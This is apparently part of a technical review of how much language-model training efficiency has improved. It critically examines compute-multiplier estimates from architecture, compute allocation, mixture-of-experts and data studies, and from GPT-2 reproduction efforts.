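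Narang and colleagues used the same training settings for every modification, which could have put some at a disadvantage. To check this, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two improved on its first result, and the better one reduced the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the ordinary transformer's 2.182. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check their implementations, and all six who replied confirmed that they were correct. The researchers argued that a useful change should work without special tuning. This standard is sensible for developers choosing a component, but it leaves open how well a rejected design might have worked with better settings.

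A later test had a similar result. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, compared 19 newer modifications with a baseline model with 1.2 billion parameters. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only two modifications clearly improved the average score on 12 benchmarks, and five clearly lowered it.

The multipliers from the MIT study therefore apply to components that had already survived years of selection, so they are weak evidence of the value of a typical published idea. Selection might also explain why the components interact, because developers kept the ones that worked with the rest of the recipe.

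### Effects that small reversions miss

The Retro and Modern Transformers have nearly the same scaling exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues take this as evidence that the four components give about the same gain at every size. They did not measure a scaling line for each component separately, so one gain that grows with size and another that shrinks could cancel out. Their models were also too small to show problems that appear only in larger ones.

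Stability is the clearest example. With normalization after each step, the 3.6-million-parameter model needs 1.87 times as much compute. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that a 6.7-billion-parameter network of this kind failed to converge and ended with a loss of 7.17, compared with 2.55 for normalization before each step. No finite compute multiplier describes that difference. A lower learning rate or longer warmup might have made the run converge, but finding the right settings would require very expensive trials.

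A modification that works at a billion parameters may still fail in a larger model. HybridNorm, one of the two successful modifications that Zhao and colleagues found, normalizes before attention but after the feed-forward network. It worked at 1.2 billion parameters, but at 3 billion, training broke down in all three attempts, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Seven other promising modifications still helped at 3 billion, but their order changed, and the best of them had ranked seventh at 1.2 billion. Small models seem more useful for testing whether a stable change helps than for predicting how much it helps.

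Some changes might help only above the sizes tested. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version of attention residuals, which let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers. The inventors had reported a benefit in a much larger model, but in Zhao and colleagues' tests the technique lowered the average benchmark score by about 6 percentage points at 1.2 billion parameters and 7 at 3 billion. The model size, the different implementation or the lack of special tuning could explain the drop. Gundlach and colleagues left mixture-of-experts designs out of their experiments because these are hard to build and measure at small scale.

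The MIT study's 128-token passages also limit what it can show about rotary positions. Developers adopted rotary encoding partly because it handles long and varying passages well. The 1.44 multiplier leaves out any benefit over thousands of tokens or on texts longer than those the model trained on.

A model can become much less capable with only a small rise in loss. For one modification, Zhao and colleagues used a simpler function in place of the step that makes attention weights sum to one. The loss rose by only 2.4%, but average benchmark accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. A compute multiplier based on loss would have greatly understated the harm.

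A FLOP count also leaves out changes in speed. Sanderson and colleagues found that FlashAttention cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for their smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one, while barely changing the number of operations. Sahin and Loftus (2025), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Enhancements for Large Language Models*, trained each version of GPT-2 Small for three hours instead of giving each a fixed amount of compute. SwiGLU lowered perplexity by about 2 points, even though it slowed training to about 20,000 steps, compared with 22,000 for the baseline. RMSNorm left perplexity unchanged and increased the number of tokens processed per second by about 2%.

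In the same project, Muon made perplexity slightly worse and training 6% slower, whereas it was one of the most valuable changes in Sengupta's experiment. Sahin and Loftus suspected that they had not tuned Muon well enough.

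## Extrapolating to large compute and choosing a reference

To explain progress in much larger language models, Gundlach and colleagues fitted lines to experiments of at most about 2 × 10^17 FLOP and extended them to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget they use for a leading model in 2023. They estimate that an LSTM would need about 3,360 times as much compute to match a good transformer trained with that budget.

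### From fitted lines to a decade of progress

The estimate is a product of the multipliers for separate steps. The last column is arithmetic on those multipliers.

| Step | Multiplier at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Kaplan Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla allocation | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Whole path | about 3,360 | 100% |

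The Kaplan Transformer is the Retro Transformer with compute split between model size and data by a rule Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. At large budgets, this rule produces models that are too big and trained on too little text. Switching to the split that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022 gives the multiplier of 3.7. The multiplier of 2.6 is roughly the 1.33-fold gain from the Retro to the Modern Transformer times a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. Gundlach and colleagues based the twofold figure on other papers.

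The multipliers combine by multiplication, so credit can be divided among the three steps using logarithms, which add. In powers of ten, the steps contribute 2.55, 0.57 and 0.41, for a total of 3.53. The LSTM and allocation steps, whose multipliers depend on scale, make up 88% of this. Ordinary percentages would sum to more than 100%, since removing the factor of 2.6 alone would lower the total multiplier by 62%, and removing the factor of 3.7 alone would lower it by 73%.

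The allocation step does not affect the total. Gundlach and colleagues trained the Retro Transformer with plenty of data, then calculated how much worse it would do under the 2020 rule. This adjustment divides the extrapolated gain over the LSTM, about 1,300, by 3.7 to give 352, and the next step multiplies it by 3.7 again. An error in the allocation formula would shift some of the gain from one row of the table to another without changing the total or the 88%.

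Treating the smaller changes as scale-invariant matters more. The fitted lines for the LSTM and the Modern Transformer imply a multiplier of about 3,600 at this budget, even without mixture-of-experts, but the corresponding steps in the table give only about 1,700. One reason is that the table keeps the gain from the Retro to the Modern Transformer at 1.33, while the gain implied by the fitted lines grows to about 2 by 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Since the two exponents differ by only 0.004, the experiment cannot show which treatment is better.

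The revision halved the first version's total of 6,930 because a modest change in the fits reduced the multiplier from the LSTM to the Kaplan Transformer from 725 to 352. The other two multipliers stayed the same.

The total's start and end dates are also approximate. Gundlach and colleagues argue that their plain LSTM design was available in 2012, but they trained it with settings mostly from 2017, so the total leaves out most of what researchers learned about training LSTMs in those five years. For the end date, Epoch AI points out that the MIT study's "compute frontier" is a trend line through a database of notable models. Chinchilla used about 45 times as much compute in 2022 as this line gives for 2023. With Chinchilla's budget as the reference, the same method would give a total of about 12,000.

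### Extending the lines

Epoch AI considers the study important evidence but calls it suspicious to draw conclusions about models five orders of magnitude larger from experiments below 10^18 FLOP (below 10^17 for the LSTMs). The gain might depend on scale in one range of compute but not in another.

The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. The calculation estimates how much compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Even before the scale-invariant changes, the answer is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a hundred million times the compute of the largest LSTM in the experiment. The fitted points cover only one to two orders of magnitude, so the estimate assumes that the LSTM's line stays straight for eight more.

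Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are small. They say that the papers that first explored many of these methods, including the LSTM study by Melis and colleagues, used similar scales, and that their transformer's exponent agrees with those from larger studies. According to Epoch AI, Gundlach said the project had little compute.

The reply is stronger for the transformer than for the LSTM, because other researchers have trained transformers across most of the range and the loss kept falling roughly as a power law. Nobody has done the same with a plain LSTM. The first version of the paper compares its extrapolated gain of about 91 for 2017 with an estimate by Sanderson and colleagues of 20 to 50 at around 10^19 FLOP. The two roughly agree, which is mildly reassuring, but the comparison covers only the first part of the extrapolation.

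Gundlach and colleagues also tested how sensitive the total is to the difference between the exponents by making that difference 25% smaller or larger. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they held the losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they held the coefficient A fixed.

The published coefficients roughly reproduce both ranges if the LSTM's exponent rises from 0.067 to 0.0735 or falls to 0.0605. The ranges differ so much because the LSTM's line pivots around a different point in each test. Holding A fixed pivots the line at 1 FLOP, so by 10^16 FLOP the reducible loss has already changed by 27%. At the favorable end, the LSTM's reducible loss at 10^16 FLOP would be about 2.65, lower than the Modern Transformer's 2.80, which contradicts the experiment. The total of 17 is therefore not a serious possibility. The range from 485 to 35,860 is much more informative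 because its lines stay close to the measurements.

Even the narrower range is not a confidence interval, because the 25% is an assumption. Changing the LSTM's exponent by 0.0065 changes the ratio between its reducible losses at the two ends of a tenfold compute range by only 1.5%, which is small compared with possible tuning errors.

The 88% share varies much less than the total. If the scale-invariant changes stay at 2.6, the share is about 85% when the total is 485 and 91% when it is 35,860. The conclusion that most of the gain depends on scale can therefore still hold if the total has a large error, but it would be wrong if LSTMs and transformers had the same exponent.

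Training larger LSTMs would narrow the range considerably. At 10^19 FLOP, about a hundred times the compute of the largest LSTM in the experiment, the fitted line predicts a reducible loss of about 2.12, while the two ends of the range predict 2.02 and 2.21. A few well-tuned LSTMs trained near that budget could distinguish these cases.

### Dividing compute between model size and data

Training N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget who makes a model 1% larger has to train it on about 1% less text. To find the best division, Gundlach and colleagues use the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their experiments:

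L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

At the best division, a slightly larger model reduces the size term by exactly as much as the lost data increases the data term:

0.34 · 406.4/N^0.34 = 0.28 · 410.7/D^0.28

Combining this with C = 6ND shows that N should grow as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55. The 2020 rule is very different:

N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) · C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27

When the budget grows tenfold, the 2020 rule makes the model 5.4 times as large and uses 1.9 times as much text. With the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the model grows 2.8-fold and the text 3.5-fold. By 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the two recommendations are far apart:

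| | 2020 rule | Chinchilla formula |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 billion | 5.8 billion |
| Tokens | 43 billion | 370 billion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Reducible loss | 0.53 | 0.43 |

Gundlach and colleagues turn the difference in loss into a multiplier by calculating how much compute a model with the best division would need to reach the higher loss. Such a model needs about 5.4 × 10^19/r^6.5 FLOP to reach a reducible loss of r. The 2020 rule's reducible loss is 22% too high, so the multiplier is 1.22^6.5, or about 3.7.

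Substituting the 2020 rule into the loss formula gives the multiplier at any budget:

M(C) = 1.85 × 10^(−20) · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

| Compute under the 2020 rule (FLOP) | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 |
| 10^18 | 1.1 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |

The two rules recommend almost the same model near 10^19 FLOP. The 2020 rule makes models too small below that budget and too large above it. Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the correction took until 2022 partly because finding the mistake required many expensive runs and it made little difference until training runs became very large.

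The paper also gives a simpler approximation for large budgets, 6.13 × 10^(−12) · C^0.508, which omits the loss from limited model size. At 10^23 FLOP it gives a multiplier of 3.0 instead of 7.3. The omitted term is only about 13% of the reducible loss at that budget, but the power of 6.5 amplifies the difference to a factor of about 2.5. The approximation becomes accurate only at much larger budgets.

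These multipliers fix the older method's budget, unlike the LSTM extrapolation. A model built by the 2020 rule needs about 7 times as much compute to match a model with the better division at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Fixing the newer method's budget instead, as in this example, would give the allocation step more credit and the LSTM step less.

The 2020 rule also shows the risk of extrapolating from small models. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) used the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to simulate 20 models in the size range that Kaplan and colleagues had studied, from about 800 parameters to 1.6 billion, and likewise left the token table out of the parameter count. A power law fitted to the best model size at each level of compute had an exponent close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73, although the formula behind the simulation has a much smaller one. In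 the paper's description of model sizes, the token table holds half of all parameters when the rest of the network has about 10 million, and more than half in smaller models. The relation between compute and the best model size therefore bends at small scales, and a power law fitted there has the wrong exponent for larger scales.

All the LSTMs and nearly all the transformers in the MIT experiment are below that size. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this mistake because they count the token table in both parameters and compute, but their slopes could be misleading for similar reasons.

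Another assumption is that the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues is correct. *Skaling* (2026) raises the sum of the size and data terms to an additional fitted power. The equation for the best split between size and data stays the same, but the fitted constants and the recommended number of tokens per parameter differ. At the largest budgets, the two recommendations differ by a factor of about 100. An error that large would greatly change the 3.7 but would not affect the MIT study's total.

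The multiplier also describes developers only if they followed the 2020 rule, and OpenAI, where Kaplan and colleagues worked, did not follow it closely for GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, using about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the rule, the same budget would train about 510 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, GPT-3 needed about 3 times as much compute as a well-balanced model, while a model that followed the rule would have needed 11 times as much. Developers have also departed from the Chinchilla division, often training small models on much more text than it recommends because small models are cheaper to run. The 3.7 therefore measures the difference between two published recommendations and probably overstates how much developers gained in practice.

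### One series of models, several rates of progress

When a gain grows with compute, its annual rate depends on which old method is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Modern Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series gains 63% a year over an LSTM. It shows no annual gain over a transformer without mixture-of-experts (a dense transformer), because they assume mixture-of-experts is worth a factor of 2 at every scale.

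Growth in compute is enough to produce the 63%. With the Retro Transformer's exponent, and with the stated budget given to the transformer, the transformer's multiplier over the LSTM grows as compute to the power 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33. The compute of leading models grew about 4.1-fold a year, which would raise the multiplier by about 59% a year (4.1^0.33 ≈ 1.59). Rounding in the published exponents can account for the difference from 63%.

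The following table applies these rates to the study's totals, working backward from 2023. The models differ only in size and training compute.

| Year | Compute (FLOP) | Multiplier over LSTM | Multiplier over Kaplan Transformer | Multiplier over dense Modern Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.9 × 10^20 | 780 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 2021 | 7.7 × 10^20 | 1,260 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 2022 | 3.2 × 10^21 | 2,060 | 6.4 | 2 |
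| 2023 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 3,360 | 9.6 | 2 |

Measured against the Kaplan Transformer, progress seems to accelerate from 31% in the first year to 50% in the last, although this example includes no inventions since 2020. This happens because the 2020 rule becomes a worse choice as budgets grow.

Byrnes gives a similar example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only made the transformers larger. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times greater at 2025 budgets than at 2018 budgets, a researcher measuring against LSTMs would find an additional tenfold improvement, or about 39% a year, during a period with no new methods.

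The high rate measured against the LSTM is still real, since a developer who had stayed with LSTMs would fall further behind every year. But it is no reason to expect next year's methods to be better than this year's. A forecast of new discoveries should use the best current method as the reference, while an estimate of how much the switch to transformers was worth should use the LSTM and state the compute budget.

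Holding compute fixed is another way to separate the effect of discoveries from that of growth in compute. In the first version of the MIT study, the total gain by 2025 was 21,400-fold with a budget of 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Forethought notes that the same methods would give only a 155-fold gain for a developer whose budget stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of that gain came from the switch to transformers, so progress at a fixed budget looks like one large jump followed by small refinements.

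### Mixture-of-experts at larger scales

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one large one. A small network called the router selects a few experts for each token. The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters but use only a small fraction of them, called the active parameters, for each token.

Gundlach and colleagues chose their factor of 2 from several published comparisons, most of which found a gain of about twofold or less. They left the effect of scale to future work. A commenter on their LessWrong announcement, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argued that such comparisons are often unfair to mixture-of-experts because it needs more text per active parameter. The commenter estimated a threefold gain when 1 in 8 parameters is active and a sixfold gain when 1 in 32 is, based on another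 paper's experiments that trained each design on a suitable amount of data.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (*Towards Greater Leverage*, 2025) studied the question with more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They first worked out how the best learning rate, batch size and division of compute change with budget, separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models. At any given budget, the best mixture-of-experts model used less compute per token and trained on more text than the best dense model, which supports the commenter's objection.

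They then varied the total number of experts while keeping the compute per token constant, using budgets from about 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Loss fell steadily as the active share of experts shrank, down to the smallest share they tried, 0.8%. The advantage over dense models also grew with compute. For a design with about 3% of its experts active, their fitted formula gives a multiplier of about 2.9 at 10^18 FLOP, 4.5 at 10^20 and 7.2 at 10^22. The multiplier grows by about 26% for every tenfold increase in compute, much more slowly than the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

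Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, Tian and colleagues tested their extrapolation with a larger run. They trained two models on the same trillion tokens: a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, and Ling-mini-beta, a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active for each token. Ling-mini-beta reached a slightly lower loss and slightly better benchmark results with about a seventh of the compute. By the 6ND rule with active parameters, it used about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 17 times the largest budget in the experiments behind the formula. This is good evidence that a factor of 2 is too low for this design at this scale, though one successful test cannot establish the growth rate. The comparison also leaves out memory, and Ling-mini-beta has nearly three times as many parameters to store.

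Researchers have not settled how large the gain is or how fast it grows. Forethought cites other scaling laws that imply a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, more than four times the gain from Tian and colleagues' formula at that budget. By contrast, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions in which adding experts mainly lowers the loss curve without making it steeper.

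Replacing the factor of 2 with 7.2 would raise the MIT study's total from 3,360 to about 12,000. But that would be wrong for the period the study covers, because the best recent designs came later. Gundlach stressed in an online comment that the study stops in the first half of 2023 and deliberately leaves out later methods. A constant factor of 2 is hard to defend for estimates of progress since then.

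It also changes the comparison with dense transformers. If the multiplier grows by 26% for every tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the multiplier rises by about 15% a year. The series of models that made no progress against a dense transformer would then gain about 15% a year against the same reference, still without any new invention.

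## Crossing old and new models with old and new data

Most of the experiments so far trained old and new networks on the same text, so they could not measure improvements in the text itself. Developers have become much better at collecting and filtering web pages since 2019. Patel and Han tried to separate this progress from improvements in models by training models with recipes from seven years on text from those same years.

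### Seven recipes and seven corpora

The recipes range from GPT-2's, from 2019, to OLMo-2's, from 2025. The newer ones add most of the components from the reversion tests, such as rotary positions and SwiGLU, along with better initialization and measures to stabilize training.

The oldest dataset is OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. It contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest is UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and was filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model.

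Patel and Han used five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They calculated compute as 6ND and left the token table out of N. For each combination of recipe and corpus, they tried different model sizes at each budget and chose the best. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget would train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens.

Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer, passages of 2,048 tokens and batches of 262,144 tokens. To set the learning rates, Patel and Han searched at five anchor points covering three model sizes and two ratios of tokens to parameters. They then fitted a formula with exponents shared by all recipes and a separate constant for each. For OLMo-2, they instead used the settings its developers had published for small models.

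Errors in these settings matter more when comparing recipes than when comparing corpora. If two corpora are tested with the same recipe, a poor learning rate harms both and much of the error cancels. Two recipes can have different errors, which directly change the multiplier. Patel and Han therefore expect the true uncertainty in their model multipliers to be larger than their error bars.

### Why loss cannot be the yardstick

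A model's loss depends on how predictable the text is, so a model with a lower loss on one corpus is not necessarily better than a model with a higher loss on another. Testing all the models on the same text does not solve this problem, because it favors models trained on similar text.

Loss on held-out text can be a misleading way to compare models trained on different data. In a small experiment, *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026) compared models trained on FineWeb, a public corpus of web pages, with models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of its most educational pages. On held-out FineWeb text, one FineWeb model had a loss of 3.94, better than a FineWeb-Edu model's 4.17. But after further training on examples of instructions and answers, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 17 out of 100 on answering new instructions, while the FineWeb model scored 9.

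Patel and Han therefore used loss only to choose the best model size within each combination, where the text stays the same. They compared combinations using the ten OLMES tests, which are mostly multiple-choice and also favor some kinds of training text over others. A corpus of web articles may prepare a model for general-knowledge questions better than one with many patents and computer programs, even if the second corpus is more useful for other tasks.

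### Twelvefold from data, 3.7-fold from models

Patel and Han calculated each multiplier by taking the old method's score at a given budget and finding the smallest budget at which the new method reached it. At 10^19 FLOP, the gain from 2019 to 2025 was 12.0-fold for data and 3.7-fold for models. With about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, a model trained on the 2025 corpus could therefore match one trained on the 2019 corpus with 10^19 FLOP.

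Patel and Han describe the data gain as 3.24 times as large as the model gain, which is the ratio of the two multipliers. On a logarithmic scale, the data gain equals 3.6 doublings of compute and the model gain equals 1.9, so data accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain.

Progress was not steady from year to year. The GPT-NeoX recipe did better than GPT-2's at every budget up to 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP but worse at 10^19. Noise in the test scores may explain this reversal, because GPT-NeoX had a lower loss than GPT-2 on held-out text from FineWeb-Edu. Training with the GPT-3 recipe produced sudden gradient spikes on the Pile, a corpus of 22 sources including scientific papers, legal opinions and parliamentary debates.

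The Pile also did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The Pile's creators had aimed for variety more than careful filtering, and Patel and Han suspect that much of its specialized text helps little with the OLMES questions. They expect the Pile to overtake the much smaller OpenWebText at larger budgets. The multipliers for the Pile and GPT-NeoX are less certain than the others because they depend on extrapolation.

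### Why the gains do not multiply

If the data and model gains were fully independent, using both should reduce the required compute by a factor of about 44 (12.0 × 3.7). Patel and Han also compared the 2019 recipe and corpus directly with the 2025 pair and found an average joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years.

| Improvement | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
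|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Models | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Product of the two | 1.88 | 44 |
| Both, measured together | 1.57 | 15 |

The error range for the joint gain, 1.49-fold to 1.65-fold a year, compounds to 11-fold to 20-fold over the whole period. Even if both separate gains were at the bottom of their ranges, their product would be about 26-fold. These ranges cover only one standard deviation on each side, so chance could explain the difference, but it is not the most likely explanation.

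Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent. Their evidence is the full grid of 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, to which they fitted a formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and each corpus. The formula explained 88% of the variance in the test scores.

Even when scores add, compute multipliers may not multiply. The grid shows how many points each improvement adds at a fixed budget, while a multiplier shows how far the budget can fall before those points are lost. If every combination gained the same number of points from a tenfold increase in compute, additive scores would mean that the multipliers multiply. But if the 2025 pair gained 40% more points than the others from that increase, its advantage would disappear faster as compute fell, and perfectly additive scores would be compatible with a 15-fold joint gain. The pair's multiplier would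 then grow with compute, so 15 would be too low for larger budgets.

The improvements could also overlap. An additive formula can explain most of the variance in a grid and still mispredict the score for the newest recipe on the newest corpus. Patel and Han trained only one model per cell, so they could not distinguish a real interaction from random variation between runs. The formula also has 12 adjustable effects for 49 scores, enough to fit some of the noise. The standard correction for this lowers the explained variance from 88% to 84%. Repeating only the four combinations of oldest and newest recipe with oldest and newest corpus, at several budgets and with several seeds, would test the claim much better than the full grid does.

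If the gains overlap, the division of credit depends on the order of the improvements. Suppose both separate gains are measured from the 2019 pair. Improving the data first would have given a factor of 12, and the newer recipe would then have contributed a further factor of only 1.25. Improving the recipe first would have given a factor of 3.7, and the newer data would then have contributed a further factor of about 4. On a log scale, data's share of the total gain is 92% in the first case and 52% in the second. Data deserves at least half the credit either way, but "mostly data" describes the first case much better than the second.

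### What changes at larger scales

Patel and Han argue that research on models mattered mainly because it made much larger training runs possible. As models, passages and computer clusters grow, gradients can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and training can become too slow. Better normalization and initialization and FlashAttention help with these problems.

The argument is plausible, and failures of old normalization schemes in networks with billions of parameters support it. But the experiment cannot test it, because all its models were small. The experiment also leaves out some efficiency gains that matter after training. Grouped-query attention, for example, reduces the memory a model needs when generating text but does not reduce the training compute needed to reach a given test score.

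The gain from data could shrink or grow with scale. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit especially from careful filtering because they have little capacity to spare for poor text. Larger models can absorb more of it, and strict filtering may leave them with so little text that they have to repeat it many times. Filtering can also hurt when enough text remains. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* found that aggressive filtering of web pages could make a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks, possibly because the filter's measure of quality was only a rough proxy for usefulness.

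However, newer corpora are also larger, an advantage that these budgets hardly test. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model would not use all 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText until its budget reached about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, more than twice the largest budget in the experiment. At 10^22 FLOP, training would require about 20 passes through the corpus. A larger corpus would avoid that repetition even if its text were no better. The 12-fold gain therefore mainly reflects the quality of the text and its suitability for the tests.

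These results cover only some ways of improving data quality. Most of the newer corpora are selections from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl. Patel and Han did not test text written by experts or generated by other models.

### Rebuilding GPT-2

Another way to study progress since 2019 is to see how cheaply people can now match an old model. GPT-2, which OpenAI released that year, is a popular choice. Its smallest version has 124 million parameters and its largest about 1.5 billion. Projects of this kind usually try to match GPT-2's results rather than repeat its training exactly, so they combine improvements in hardware, software, data and models.

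In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) estimates that the largest version of GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. He took the figures from a 2019 Reddit thread and a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Other estimates put the cost at about $50,000.

In July 2024, Karpathy reproduced the 1.6-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 in 24 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. The run cost $672, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), a summary of his account. He trained on FineWeb-Edu, and the model matched the original on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

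Gundlach divided this fall in cost into three factors, which multiply to about 74 if the original cost was $50,000. Better hardware accounts for a factor of about 11, based on peak operations per dollar. Karpathy's run also needed about a third as many operations as the original, which Gundlach attributes to better data and to not repeating the same text many times. The remaining factor of about 2.25 would come from software that keeps the processors busier.

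This split depends on how many passes GPT-2's training made over its data. OpenAI published neither that number nor the data. Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28*, estimates the data at about 10 billion tokens, based on OpenAI's statement that it contained 40 gigabytes of text. Gundlach assumes 10 passes, the number Karpathy uses. Epoch AI considers 12 most likely, but its estimates average around 20. Thomas calculated about 42 from the report of another developer, who had used 60 passes over a different dataset as an equivalent amount of training.

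The table repeats Gundlach's calculation for each of these numbers. The last column also halves the hardware gain, because Gundlach used a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H100, which applies only to matrices with a special pattern of zeros. The peak for the ordinary 16-bit arithmetic of most training runs is about half as high.

| Passes over GPT-2's data | Gain from data and its use | Left for software, hardware gain of 11 | Left for software, hardware gain of 5.5 |
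|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 6 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 42 | 13 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 60 | 18 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A value below 1 would mean that software had become less efficient since 2019. With the lower original cost of $43,000, even 20 passes would give a value slightly below 1 in the third column. Gundlach considers such results nonsensical, which is partly why he uses 10 passes. With the lower hardware gain, however, 20 passes are plausible and even 42 are possible. We therefore can't tell from the cost figures whether data and its use saved a factor of 3 or 13.

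A large saving in this column would not necessarily mean the text had become much better. If GPT-2 was trained on the same pages 42 times, it probably learned little from most of the later passes. Its developers could have saved much of that compute by stopping earlier or collecting more pages of the same quality. Gundlach estimates that better text, with the amount held fixed, was worth a factor of 2 to 4. He thinks developers gained more from learning how to use data.

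This is less than the data gain Patel and Han found, which averaged 1.51-fold a year and would give about 8-fold over the five years from GPT-2 to Karpathy's run. Their models read each corpus at most about once, so repetition cannot explain the difference. The choice of test might explain it, because Gundlach relied mainly on HellaSwag, while OLMES also includes school-style questions that favor educational text. Patel and Han's controlled experiment is better evidence than Gundlach's informal estimate for models of the size it covers.

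### Faster training on the same machine

Karpathy has since built *nanochat*, a small program for training chatbots, and uses it to test how quickly one machine can reach GPT-2's level. When *nanochat* launched in October 2025, reaching that level took about 12 hours at $24 an hour (Willison, 2025). By January 2026, it took 3.04 hours and cost about $73. Karpathy, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), calls this a 600-fold cost reduction since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year.

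A comparison with Karpathy's 2024 run is more informative about training methods. Both runs used eight H100s and FineWeb-Edu, so neither hardware nor data explains why the second was about eight times as fast. It took 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, compared with roughly 3 × 10^20 for the first, so most of the speedup came from doing less arithmetic. Karpathy credits changes such as the Muon optimizer and value embeddings, which are extra tables of numbers that add many parameters but almost no computation.

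Karpathy's eightfold gain in 18 months seems hard to reconcile with Patel and Han's 3.7-fold gain from six years of models. One reason is that Patel and Han chose widely known published recipes, and none of the changes they list is as recent as Muon. They also used each recipe over a hundredfold range of compute, whereas Karpathy tuned his for one target. His target also changed between runs, from HellaSwag in 2024 to beating GPT-2 on CORE, an average over 22 tests, for *nanochat*.

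A competition with fixed data shows how much a narrow target can speed up training. Contestants try to train a network about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb as fast as possible. From May 2024 to March 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, according to the AI evaluation organization METR (2026). Gundlach estimates that nearly all of the speedup came from using fewer operations, but warns that some of the winning changes work only at this size. The competition started from a fairly plain program, so the early records may include gains that tuning the old recipe would also have produced.

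The *nanochat* records also include a small test of data. Replacing FineWeb-Edu with the ClimbMix corpus cut training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours (Karpathy, 2025, *nanochat*), a speedup of about 1.4 times, though Karpathy also used a slightly smaller model. Three earlier replacements had made results worse. Those corpora may have been of lower quality, but a recipe tuned on FineWeb-Edu could also suit other text less well.

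These records involve more luck than their precise times imply. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists the CORE scores of seven identical runs with ClimbMix, which ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Only four beat GPT-2's 0.2565. The seven runs averaged 0.0006 above GPT-2, about a third of the standard error of that average. Three earlier records beat GPT-2 by only 0.001 to 0.004 points, less than the typical difference between two of these runs. The later improvement to 1.80 hours is better supported, since five runs averaged 0.269. An automated AI research system found the changes behind it by experimenting on a smaller model.

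### Where the original is still better

Reproductions of GPT-2's smallest version show that the apparent gain depends heavily on the test. In May 2024, Karpathy trained this version on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). Gundlach notes that a model like this can match the original on HellaSwag with about a tenth of the tokens, again assuming the original made 10 passes over its training data.

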